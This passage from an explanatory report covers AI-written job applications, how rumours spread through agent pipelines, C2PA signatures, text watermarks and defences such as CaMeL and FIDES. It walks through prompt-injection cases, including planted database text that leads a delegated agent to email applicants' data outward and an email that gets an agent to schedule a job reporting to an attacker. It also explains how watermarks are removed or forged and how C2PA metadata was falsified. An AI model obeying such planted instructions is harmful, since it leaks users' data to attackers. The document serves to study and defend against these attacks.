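Newer data come from actual applications. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, using over 5 million letters for 100,000 jobs, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter*. Workers with access to the tool wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely, and they got more callbacks. The letters of weaker writers improved most.

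*Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest improvements among weaker applicants, but no increase in interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard parts of the letter that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they valued a good letter written by a person more highly.

The two results on callbacks don't necessarily conflict. In the study by Cui and colleagues, applicants used the tool for only a minority of applications, so its users were competing mostly against letters written without it. Their advantage may not last if most applicants start using the tool. In experiments by Baxi and colleagues, adding praise to a résumé stopped helping once most applicants had done it.

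AI drafting can also make employers' job posts less informative. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of a job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they filled no more jobs than employers who weren't offered a draft. The additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, and the drafts were more generic, so jobseekers wasted time on them.

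All these studies measure how people responded to the text. Screening software that reads the same letters can't recover a difference that is no longer in them, though it might detect differences that a busy recruiter misses.

### Giving everyone the same rewrite

When some applicants have a better AI tool than others, an employer may select for the tool. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, had several models rewrite résumés and scored the results against a job description for a product manager. After a rewrite by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, résumés from people in a different occupation scored about as well as unedited résumés from people in the right one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, did little to raise the average score. Rewriting a résumé a second time with the same model changed it much less than the first rewrite did.

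That last finding led to a proposed remedy in which the employer runs every submitted résumé through its own LLM, scores both versions and keeps the better score, so each applicant has two chances (or "tickets"). The rewrite polishes the résumés of applicants who haven't used a good model and adds little for those who have.

For a résumé that would fail without any rewriting, the chance of acceptance is

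1 − P(applicant's rewrite fails) × P(employer's rewrite fails).

Suppose the better tool gets such a résumé through 60% of the time, the worse tool 20%, and the employer's own tool 50%. If the employer considers only the version each applicant submits, the gap between the two applicants is 40 percentage points. If it also considers a version from its own tool, and an applicant gets through when either version passes, their chances are 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, assuming the outcomes are independent. The gap falls to 20 percentage points.

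Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme never widens the gap or lowers the share of qualified people accepted, as long as the employer can keep the same threshold without accepting anyone unqualified. The employer can do this if its model is no stronger than the best one applicants use. A stronger model could push an unqualified applicant's résumé over the threshold, and the employer would then have to raise it.

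They tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers. The employer and half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, while the other half of the applicants had a weaker model or none. The table shows the share of qualified applicants accepted and the gap between the two halves, with one ticket and with two.

| What the other half had | Role | Qualified applicants accepted | Gap in percentage points |
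|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | Project manager | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| No LLM | Designer | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Project manager | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Designer | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Project manager | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Designer | 33% → 36% | 0 → 1 |

The scheme helped most when the other half of applicants had no LLM, and it made almost no difference when they had GPT-4o mini, which was free at the time. All of these models are now old, and the scheme's value today depends on how much worse free tools are than paid ones. Even with two tickets, most qualified applicants failed, though "qualified" here means only that the résumé came from the right occupation.

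The proof also assumes that an LLM changes a résumé's style but not facts such as years of experience. The experiment's prompt told the models not to add facts. If an applicant's tool invents a job, the employer's tool will polish the false entry along with the rest of the résumé.

### Making false claims expensive again

An employer or a lender can also check claims. In September 2026, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, added such checks to the model of gaming. With simple linear costs, the price of faking a piece of evidence is

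cost of the fake + p × Δ,

where p is the probability of getting caught and Δ is what the applicant then loses, including the loan or job they were after.

In one example, a loan applicant just short of the threshold can misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, inflate income for 0.3, or earn a real credential for 0.6. Being caught in a lie adds a loss of 2. When the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of misreporting assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies about assets. At a 40% detection rate, that cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Detection rates of 20% for assets and 15% for income would be just enough to make lying no better than earning the credential.

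Checks can keep evidence useful when a higher pass mark can't. Without them, a lender has to give less weight to a feature that applicants can easily fake, even if it's informative about honest applicants. But checks can also harm honest people by falsely accusing them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts everyone's welfare will prefer frequent checks with mild penalties. Their results come from theory and numerical experiments, and assume that applicants know the detection rate.

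Checking a letter's claims can reveal that an applicant never worked for a company, but it won't reveal a problem with a well-written letter whose contents are true. The evaluators in the ChatGPT experiment seem to have wanted a different kind of evidence. They were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research when the writer could use ChatGPT, and in a follow-up survey about hiring, the most popular alternative was an interview.

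### Do models prefer their own writing?

When an LLM screens job applications, an applicant's choice of writing tool might affect the result. An LLM judge shows self-preference when it favours text it wrote over text by a person or a different model. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* points out that this differs from familiar biases about race or gender because it depends on which model wrote the text and which one judges it. Applicants who happen to use the employer's model could benefit without knowing it.

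A model may favor its own text even when the text contains no planted instruction. One plausible reason is familiarity. A model writes by choosing likely words, so it assigns its own text a higher probability than most other text, and it may treat predictable text as well written.

A high score for machine-written text doesn't prove self-preference, since the text may be better. The scoring program that Cohen and colleagues used compares the words in a résumé with those in the job description and doesn't use an LLM to judge them. AI rewrites still raised the scores, so self-preference can't be the reason in that case.

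A fair test of whether a model favours its own writing needs two versions of the same résumé with the same facts, shown in both orders to at least two models. Suppose model A wrote one version and model B the other, and A chooses its own version 70% of the time while B chooses A's version 55% of the time. Both models may choose A's version more often because it is better written, but the 15-point difference depends on which model is judging. Ratings by people who don't know which model wrote each version would help to show whether both models prefer a style that people don't.

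The product-ranking benchmark described earlier includes half of such a test, with a Qwen model as the filter but no Llama filter for comparison. The Qwen filter flagged persuasive descriptions written by Llama far more often than those written by Qwen, although both sets raised products' rankings about equally. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so would a subtler writing style in Qwen's descriptions, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two without a Llama filter.

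### How a claim loses its source

AI systems increasingly read each other's summaries. In an invented example, an anonymous account posts that a company's finance chief may have resigned. A model that summarizes the day's news shortens this to "finance chief reportedly resigns". A second model, asked for risks, lists "resignation of the finance chief", and a third turns the list into a risk score of 8 out of 10. Each model did roughly what its developer wanted, but the trading program at the end receives only the score, without the original post's uncertainty or its anonymous source.

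Summaries easily lose hedges and sources because they have to be short, and a phrase like "an anonymous account claims" can be cut without changing the topic. Structured data makes this loss more likely. A form with a field for an event but none for its source has no place to record the doubt, and a single number can't convey the source or the doubt.

If an AI summariser produces the same summary for a rumour and a confirmed report, any system that reads only the summary has to treat the two alike, however well it reasons. To tell them apart, it would have to read the original.

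Dropping a hedge can also make a false story more effective, since a false report in one test by Wang and Saxena had much less effect when its wording was hedged. Summaries can also add caution, as they did in the star layout.

Copying can also make one claim look like several. Suppose a rumour has a 20% chance of being true, and an independent report is three times as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Three independent reports would raise them to 27:4, or 87%. If three AI-written articles all rest on the same post, the correct probability is still 43%, but a system with no record of their sources will arrive at 87%.

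Wang and Saxena cite a study of automated forecasters that search a collection of news and then estimate how likely an event is. Adding LLM-written articles to a collection gathered from the web shifted the forecasters' predictions. Anyone who feeds these predictions into another system passes the shift on, probably without the articles that caused it.

### From one agent to the next

The effect of a false story on a team of agents depends on how the agents combine their views. Suppose each of three agents has a 50% chance of accepting the story, independently of the others. If all three must accept it before the team acts, the team acts on it 12.5% of the time. This rises to 50% if the team follows a majority vote, and to 87.5% if one agent's acceptance is enough.

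Two studies of trading teams, both summarised by Wang and Saxena, tested attacks that could influence only the data the agents read. In *Contagion*, the attacker slipped a limited number of harmless-looking social media posts into one analyst agent's evidence. A well-chosen layout and suitable prompts for the coordinating agent reduced the effect on the rest of the team.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* designed a separate attack for each of the four roles in its team of agents. It tried four ways of connecting the agents and concluded that no layout is inherently robust. This is consistent with the result of *Contagion*, since a layout may limit the spread of a false story that enters through one analyst and still fail when the attacker targets the agent that combines the reports. The debate and star teams that Wang and Saxena tested also differed widely in how often the trader acted on a false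 story.

The percentages for the three imaginary agents are based on the assumption that the agents make mistakes independently. If all three run on the same model and read the same post, they may well all make the same mistake.

### When many systems make the same mistake

Two programs built on the same model share its weights, so they tend to produce similar answers, and make similar mistakes, when given the same text and similar prompts. For example, ten employers might each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. The chance that all ten reject a qualified person who applies to each of them is one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all use the same model in the same way.

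Both cases produce about 1,000 wrong rejections in 10,000 decisions, but these are distributed differently among applicants. An attacker also benefits, because text tuned to one employer's system will work on the other nine.

Shared mistakes also weaken voting as a defence. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If the five judges are identical, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Suppose instead that each judge is still right 80% of the time, but 10% of submissions mislead all of them and their other mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 89% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 90%.

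Wang and Saxena argue that one false post could move many portfolios at once because thousands of trading agents read the same news under nearly identical rules. Their October experiments don't measure this effect, since they tested one agent or one team at a time. The crash in their earlier simulation also depended on agents acting at nearly the same time.

Using different models helps only where they respond differently to the same false material. In the test with real hoaxes, the three models reacted very differently to the fake Eli Lilly tweet, so a mixed group would have been split. But all three always sold after the Emulex press release. Altered images also often misled models from several companies.

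Programs that share a model can still decide differently if their prompts, data or holdings differ, just as a trading agent's reaction to fake indicators depended on what it was already about to do. A shared model may also be more accurate than the alternatives. If it wrongly rejects only 5% of qualified applicants, the ten employers together make 500 wrong rejections instead of 1,000. But if their decisions are identical, all ten reject the same 50 qualified people, whereas ten independent, less accurate systems would almost never all reject the same qualified person.

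## Provenance signals: signatures, watermarks and source labels

A claim that passes through several AI summaries can lose its source. Provenance is a record of where content came from and what has happened to it since. If that record stayed with the content, a trading program could tell a company's own announcement from an anonymous post, and a moderation filter could recognise AI-generated images.

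A provenance record can be a digital signature, a watermark or a label in the prompt. Each is evidence of where the content came from, but the right decision usually depends on whether the content is true.

### How a camera signs a photograph

The best-known standard for signed media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the signed record a manifest. Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a factory fire with a camera that supports the standard.

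1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the photo, such as when the camera took it. They also state whether the device created the file or opened an existing one, and C2PA has a separate code for material that an AI model generated.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second image with the same one. The camera stores the hash as another assertion.
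3. It collects the hashes of all the assertions in a single list, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the public key belongs to, say, the camera's maker.

With h for the hash function, the manifest forms a chain:

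image → h(image) in an assertion → h(assertion) in the claim → signature on the claim → certificate

If someone alters the picture, it no longer matches the stored hash. If they also replace the hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and they can't rewrite the claim without the private key.

A validator is a program that checks the chain. In C2PA's order, it finds the latest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the timestamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. It then checks the assertions, any earlier manifests and finally the content of the file. A file can have several manifests because an editing program adds its own. If the newspaper crops the photo, the program signs a new manifest that records the crop and keeps the camera's manifest as an "ingredient".

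### What a valid manifest proves

A valid manifest on the fire photo shows that someone with access to the private key signed the manifest's statements and that the protected part of the file hasn't changed since. It also lists the edits the software recorded.

A valid signature doesn't show that the signed statements are true. The photographer could have staged a factory fire or photographed a screen, and anyone can post the untouched file with a caption that names the wrong factory. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, which calls this the "validity gap": provenance establishes who signed the content, but not whether it is factual.

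Sometimes even the statement about origin is false. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of two C2PA-certified validators still marked the signature as valid. The other marked it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

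### How manifests get lost

A manifest is easier to remove than to forge. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) point out in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* that a screenshot creates a new image without the manifest, and that many files lose it when a social platform re-encodes them. Anyone can also delete it on purpose. A missing manifest may therefore mean that someone is hiding a picture's origin, or only that someone shared a screenshot.

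C2PA's partial remedy is to keep a second copy of the manifest in an online repository, which it also suggests for file formats that can't hold a manifest. Software can't use the hash, which C2PA calls a hard binding, to find the right copy, because re-encoding changes it. For lost manifests, C2PA proposes soft bindings, such as an invisible watermark or a fingerprint based on what the picture looks like. A soft binding can survive compression, but for the same reason it can match a slightly altered picture, so it helps a validator find the original record without proving that the file is unchanged.

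Defences against hidden text can also remove manifests. Software that renders a PDF and reads only the resulting image discards everything else in the file, including any signature, so it has to check the signature first.

### Criticism of the C2PA specifications

In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues published a security analysis of C2PA. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They concluded that nobody should rely on the system yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

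C2PA claims that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the protected part of the file. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system also needs reliable timestamps, consistent results across validators, and protection for the whole file. They found that C2PA achieves none of these five goals.

The most serious problem is that the specifications don't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked, which an authority can do if a thief copies the private key. C2PA made the check optional because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal which files somebody is looking at. The critics reply that validators could protect privacy better by downloading a complete list of revoked certificates, but C2PA forbids this method.

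Timestamps are weak because nothing in the signed data refers to them. The researchers replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and a validator displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. A system that relies on that date could misjudge whether a photo shows today's fire or last year's.

C2PA also lets a device leave part of a file unprotected, so that a photographer can later delete private details such as location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores GPS data in such a region. The researchers put a false location there, and a certified validator displayed it without detecting the change.

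Signed files can also become unverifiable over time. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025, but the unchanged file failed a year later. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA intends trusted timestamps to prevent such failures by showing that the certificate was still valid when the device signed the file.

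Version 2.3 of the specifications and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted several of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones. The coalition doesn't appear to have published a reply to the criticism. The full study is a preprint, which Golaszewski and colleagues revised in June.

The disagreement between validators may be the most awkward finding for developers. Two companies that accept only "valid" photos can reach opposite decisions about the same file because they use different validators.

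### Signatures on plain text

Most of the material that decision systems read is text, and a plain text file has no place for a manifest. C2PA therefore writes the manifest in invisible characters. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of the preceding symbol and have no shape of their own. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. A 5,000-byte manifest becomes 5,000 invisible characters, which remain in the text when somebody copies and pastes it.

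In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background note for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this breaks the rules for using these characters. The committee had already discussed a proposal for two control characters that would declare AI involvement, and had broadly agreed that such information belongs in a document's markup. Earlier attempts to put metadata into invisible characters had caused problems for search and text display. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems.

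Version 2.4 also allows a manifest in a comment block or in a web page's HTML, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The page describes a software library for all three methods.

Invisible characters can also hide instructions from people, so a careful developer may delete them before a model reads the text, which would destroy the manifest. A filter that flags them instead would flag honest publishers who sign their work, much as hidden-text detectors flag papers in which conference organisers have planted hidden text as a trap.

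### How a text watermark works

A text watermark can be a pattern in the choice of words, so it doesn't need extra characters. The standard method for language models, by Kirchenbauer and others, changes how the model picks each token.

Before a language model generates each token, the watermarking software feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then slightly raises the probability of every green token. Readers don't notice because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence, but the finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

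Let T be the number of tokens, g the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector measures how far the count exceeds this:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5,

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2.

Text without the watermark would score this high about once in 90,000 cases, provided its tokens behave like independent coin flips. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a detector has to count each one only once.

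Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. With 65% green tokens, z is 8.5 for a text of 800 tokens but only 1.3 for a 20-token headline, which is long enough to carry a false report of an arrest. Detection also works badly where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a list of figures.

A watermark detector can detect only the watermark whose key it has. An employer that tests a cover letter for one company's watermark and finds nothing has learned little about whether the applicant used another company's chatbot.

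### Removing and forging a watermark

Paraphrasing weakens a text watermark because the new words fall on the green list only by chance. Suppose someone rewrites the 200-token text so that 120 tokens lose the pattern and 80 keep it. The expected number of green tokens falls to 0.5 × 120 + 0.65 × 80 = 112, which gives z ≈ 1.7. About one unmarked text in 22 scores at least that high, so using that score as the threshold would lead to false accusations against many honest writers.

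Image watermarks have a similar weakness. Some methods train the generator to leave a hidden signature in its pictures, while others put a pattern into the random noise that the generator turns into a picture. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva summarise attacks by Zhao et al. and Saberi et al. in which an attacker with moderate resources could push detection rates for all three leading methods below 50%.

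In the opposite attack, forgery, someone puts a model's watermark on text the model didn't write. An attacker could use this to make an AI company look responsible for a threat or a libel. If a platform automatically removes watermarked news, an attacker could also get an accurate article taken down by adding the watermark to it.

Watermark designers usually guard against false alarms by requiring a scheme to be sound, meaning that a text written without any knowledge of the keys will almost never trigger the detector. This generally covers honest writers. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) explains that it doesn't cover an attacker, who can collect watermarked answers from the model, or send texts to the detector, and learn from the results. Honest writers may also lose the protection if they read and reuse a lot of watermarked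 text.

Lin and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. Let ζ be the attacker's text and y any answer the attacker has received from the watermarked model. Except with negligible probability,

the detector accepts ζ ⇔ ζ is close to some y.

A watermark is robust if small edits don't remove it, and unforgeable if an attacker can't get the detector to accept a text that is far from everything the model wrote. An ordinary digital signature can't provide both properties, because changing one letter of the text makes the signature invalid. Lin and colleagues construct a "robust signature" that also verifies messages close to a signed one, and embed it in the model's choice of words. Their detector can also recover the passage the model originally wrote, so a person can compare it with the text being checked.

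The proof covers substituted symbols but not the insertions, deletions and reordering that come with ordinary paraphrasing. The scheme is also theoretical, so there are no measured removal or forgery rates to compare with those of existing watermarks. And because the watermark is designed to survive small substitutions, an attacker could reverse the meaning of a long genuine answer by replacing "approved" with "rejected", and the detector would still accept it.

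### Laws that require marks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video these systems produce in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect the output as artificial. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. Exceptions include tools that only assist with standard editing, and published text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

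*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) gives August 2026 as the date when Article 50 of the EU AI Act takes effect. The EU amended the Act in July, partly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, so providers should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

The Act doesn't prescribe a method. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose a numerical test that requires a detector to find at least 70% of marked files after six common alterations and wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000 unmarked files. It is also unclear how the duty should apply to plain text files. Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft, at least, to argue in talks on the EU's code of practice that plain text should be exempt from enforcement.

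California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) covers only images, video and audio. It requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and to offer a free tool that detects it. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. Otsuka and colleagues warn that a system that meets the EU's rules may still break China's.

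None of these laws will stop someone determined to deceive from running an open model at home and leaving out the mark. Marked content will come disproportionately from people who use mainstream products and have no reason to remove the mark.

### AI-made does not mean false

A news agency may use AI to translate an accurate report, and a qualified applicant may use it to polish a truthful letter. The people who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 caused a market crash with a sentence they could easily have written without AI.

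Suppose 20% of the reports that reach a trading program are true, and that AI wrote 60% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. Even with a perfect detector, finding a watermark would lower the probability that a report is true only from 20% to 17.6%. If AI wrote the same share of true and false reports, the probability would stay at 20%.

Loth and colleagues describe research by Nakano and others in which disclosing AI authorship generally made text seem less trustworthy and its author less competent and less warm, although readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. If a developer told a moderation system to distrust content marked as AI-generated in the same way, the system would penalise honest users who leave the mark in place and favour those who remove it.

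A mark is useful when a decision depends on where content came from. For example, a photo competition may exclude generated images, and an AI company may want to keep its own model's output out of the next model's training data.

### What a signature is worth

Signatures can be much stronger evidence that a report is true than AI marks are, if honest sources sign more often than deceivers do. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 reports are true, as before, and that 30% of the true reports and 1.5% of the false ones carry a valid signature from a source the system recognises.

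| | True | False | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 60 | 12 | 83% |
| Unsigned | 140 | 788 | 15% |

A signature raises the probability that a report is true from 20% to 83%, because signatures are 20 times as common among true reports as among false ones. The absence of a signature lowers the probability only to 15%, because most true reports are unsigned too. A system that ignored unsigned reports would avoid nearly all the false ones but miss 140 of the 200 true ones.

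These illustrative figures depend on who signs. If 90% of true reports carried a signature, an unsigned report would have only a 2.5% chance of being true, so a missing signature would be a serious warning. If deceivers could easily get certificates and signed 15% of their false reports, a signature would raise the probability that a report is true to only 33%. The value of a signature therefore depends on which signers the system accepts. Cryptography shows that a listed signer's key produced the signature, but someone still has to decide who belongs on the list.

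### Whether agents use source labels

A signature helps only if the system that reads the report gives it the right weight. Software can check a signature using the file and the keys, but an LLM usually receives only the result, as text in its prompt, and anyone can write the same text. A report can also cite federal investigators without proving that the source exists. In a test on a trading agent, that kind of detail helped a false report succeed.

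*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether source labels affect what agents do. The researchers wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next action. In one, the agent has to email a contract to Alice. They added a statement to the prompt that either supported or contradicted the right action, and labelled its source as trusted or untrusted. When they changed the label, they kept the statement's wording and position the same, along with a policy in the prompt specifying which sources could settle the question.

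Changing only the label changed the agent's decision in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the right action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. The table shows the error rates of five open models when the statement contradicted the right action.

| Model | No added statement | Labelled trusted | Labelled untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
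| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% |
| **All five** | **6.7%** | **12.2%** | **9.5%** |

A contradicting statement raised the error rate by 5.5 percentage points when labeled trusted and by 2.8 when labeled untrusted, so the untrusted label removed about half of the effect. If the models had fully disregarded untrusted statements, the last column would match the first. Some of the "errors" in the trusted column may be reasonable, because a trusted source had contradicted the expected answer. The label had a strong effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen3-30B.

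The policy in the prompt helped some models much more than others. Without it, the error rate after untrusted statements rose from 2.7% to 20.8% for Mistral but stayed about the same for DeepSeek.

Untrusted material can also have no effect on a decision until better evidence goes missing. In one task, a traveller had authorised two bags, while an outdated preference listed four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When Liao and colleagues deleted the authorisation, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of such comparisons. A test that supplies all the right evidence would not reveal the problem, but a failed database lookup could cause it in practice.

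The tasks deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so these rates don't show how often deployed agents go wrong. The label was an ordinary line of text, so an attacker who can write "trusted" next to a false statement might get the same response from the models.

### When a valid signature supports a false claim

A genuine signature can still make matters worse. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between two software packages based on their catalogue entries. In one example, the package connreef had a newer release and 69 times as many downloads as its rival, poolwarden. But poolwarden's description falsely stated that connreef's developers had frozen it and that poolwarden was its successor, and the agent installed poolwarden.

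The October 2026 study used 72 such choices. With no defence, the false sentence misled the model in all 72. When the researchers attached a valid signature to the package, the sentence still misled the model in 69, and half of the replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the sentence. The signature proved that poolwarden's publisher had released poolwarden, but it provided no evidence about connreef.

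The researchers then tried to make the source clear to the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also applied the same changes to 353 pairs of real catalogue entries to see how often each change altered an ordinary choice.

| Change to the catalogue text | False sentence worked | Ordinary choices altered |
|---|---|---|
| Each description presented as a quotation from its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
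| The same, with a warning that nobody had checked it | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| The suspicious sentence marked as unverified and not to be used | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| The suspicious sentence deleted | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| All descriptions deleted | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Naming the publisher made no difference to the attack. The model repeated that the claim came from the rival's publisher and then treated it as fact. Marking the individual sentence worked much better, but when it failed, the model could mistake the note for an official warning about the honest package.

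To find the suspicious sentence, Louck and colleagues ask whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim, a property they call standing. If s is the publisher, u the subject of the claim and A(p) the set of parties that the catalogue authorises to make claims of type p, then the claim is admissible when

s = u or s ∈ A(p).

Poolwarden's publisher may describe poolwarden, but only the catalogue's operator, or someone it has appointed, may state that connreef is out of date. The rule compares identities that the catalogue already holds, so nobody has to find out whether connreef's developers have really stopped work. An LLM still has to extract the claim from the description, and it can make mistakes. On real entries from a software catalogue and a shop, the check flagged 6 of 645 pairs.

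Across 13 other models, the false sentence worked in 51% of decisions, ranging from none of 24 with GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 with Mistral Nemo. With the sentence deleted, the models still picked the wrong package in 10% of the cases where the attack had worked, though some of them would have done so even with no description to read.

The rule can also block useful information. The check would flag a developer's truthful warning about a security flaw in someone else's package, unless the catalogue had authorised that developer to issue it. It would also pass a publisher's lies about their own package, because s and u are the same.

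## Limiting what untrusted material can decide

Every defence described so far lets some false material through. A developer can plan for this by limiting what a misled model is able to do.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, so untrusted text is in the prompt whenever the model makes a decision. In 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and others published in 2025, the privileged model writes the whole task as a program before the agent reads any data.

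Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use an example with job applicants. A user asks for a summary of all applicant information, to go to a colleague called Julie on the messaging service Slack. Someone has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the information to an outside address. A single CaMeL agent would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a program that fetches the records, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary to Julie.
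2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the records and stores them in a variable, which the program can pass on without showing the contents to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the records, including the planted instruction. If it obeys, it can only write a bad summary, because it has no tool for sending email.
4. The interpreter sends the summary to Julie. The program has no step that sends an email, and nothing in the records can add one.

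Untrusted data can fill in values or select a branch that the program already contains, but it can't introduce a new action. This property is called control-flow integrity. CaMeL can also check a policy before each tool call, for example to stop private data from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The protection can fail when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the example with three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted text and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter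 rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL can't handle a task whose steps depend on what the agent finds, unless the planner foresaw the possibilities. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time and labels every piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When the agent derives z from x and y, it combines their labels:

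label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, FIDES checks that the decision to take it came from a trusted context. It keeps the context trusted by hiding untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does.

Suppose a user asks the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The planner's next step depends on the contents of the emails. FIDES can have a quarantined model read them and show the planner only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date and the participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The yes or no still exposes the planner to a little untrusted information, but Costa and colleagues accept this because a single such answer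 is unlikely to carry an attack.

Labels can also protect an agent that keeps notes for weeks. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a scenario in which a stranger emails a tip about a daily health check for the owner's computer. The email includes a web address, and the agent saves a summary. Days later the owner asks for the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a daily job that reports to the attacker's address. The owner did ask for the job, so it would pass a check on who gave the order.

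Maloyan and Namiot's provenance gate records every source that contributed to an item:

sources(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = sources(b₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(bₙ)

The scheduled job inherits the stranger's email as a source, so it needs the owner's approval. Each approval covers one exact action, including its destination, and works only once. Maloyan and Namiot have built part of the gate but haven't yet measured how many attacks it stops. The gate could also interrupt people often, because it treats everything that has entered the model's context since the session began as a source. One untrusted email would therefore affect every consequential action after it.

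### Protection and its cost

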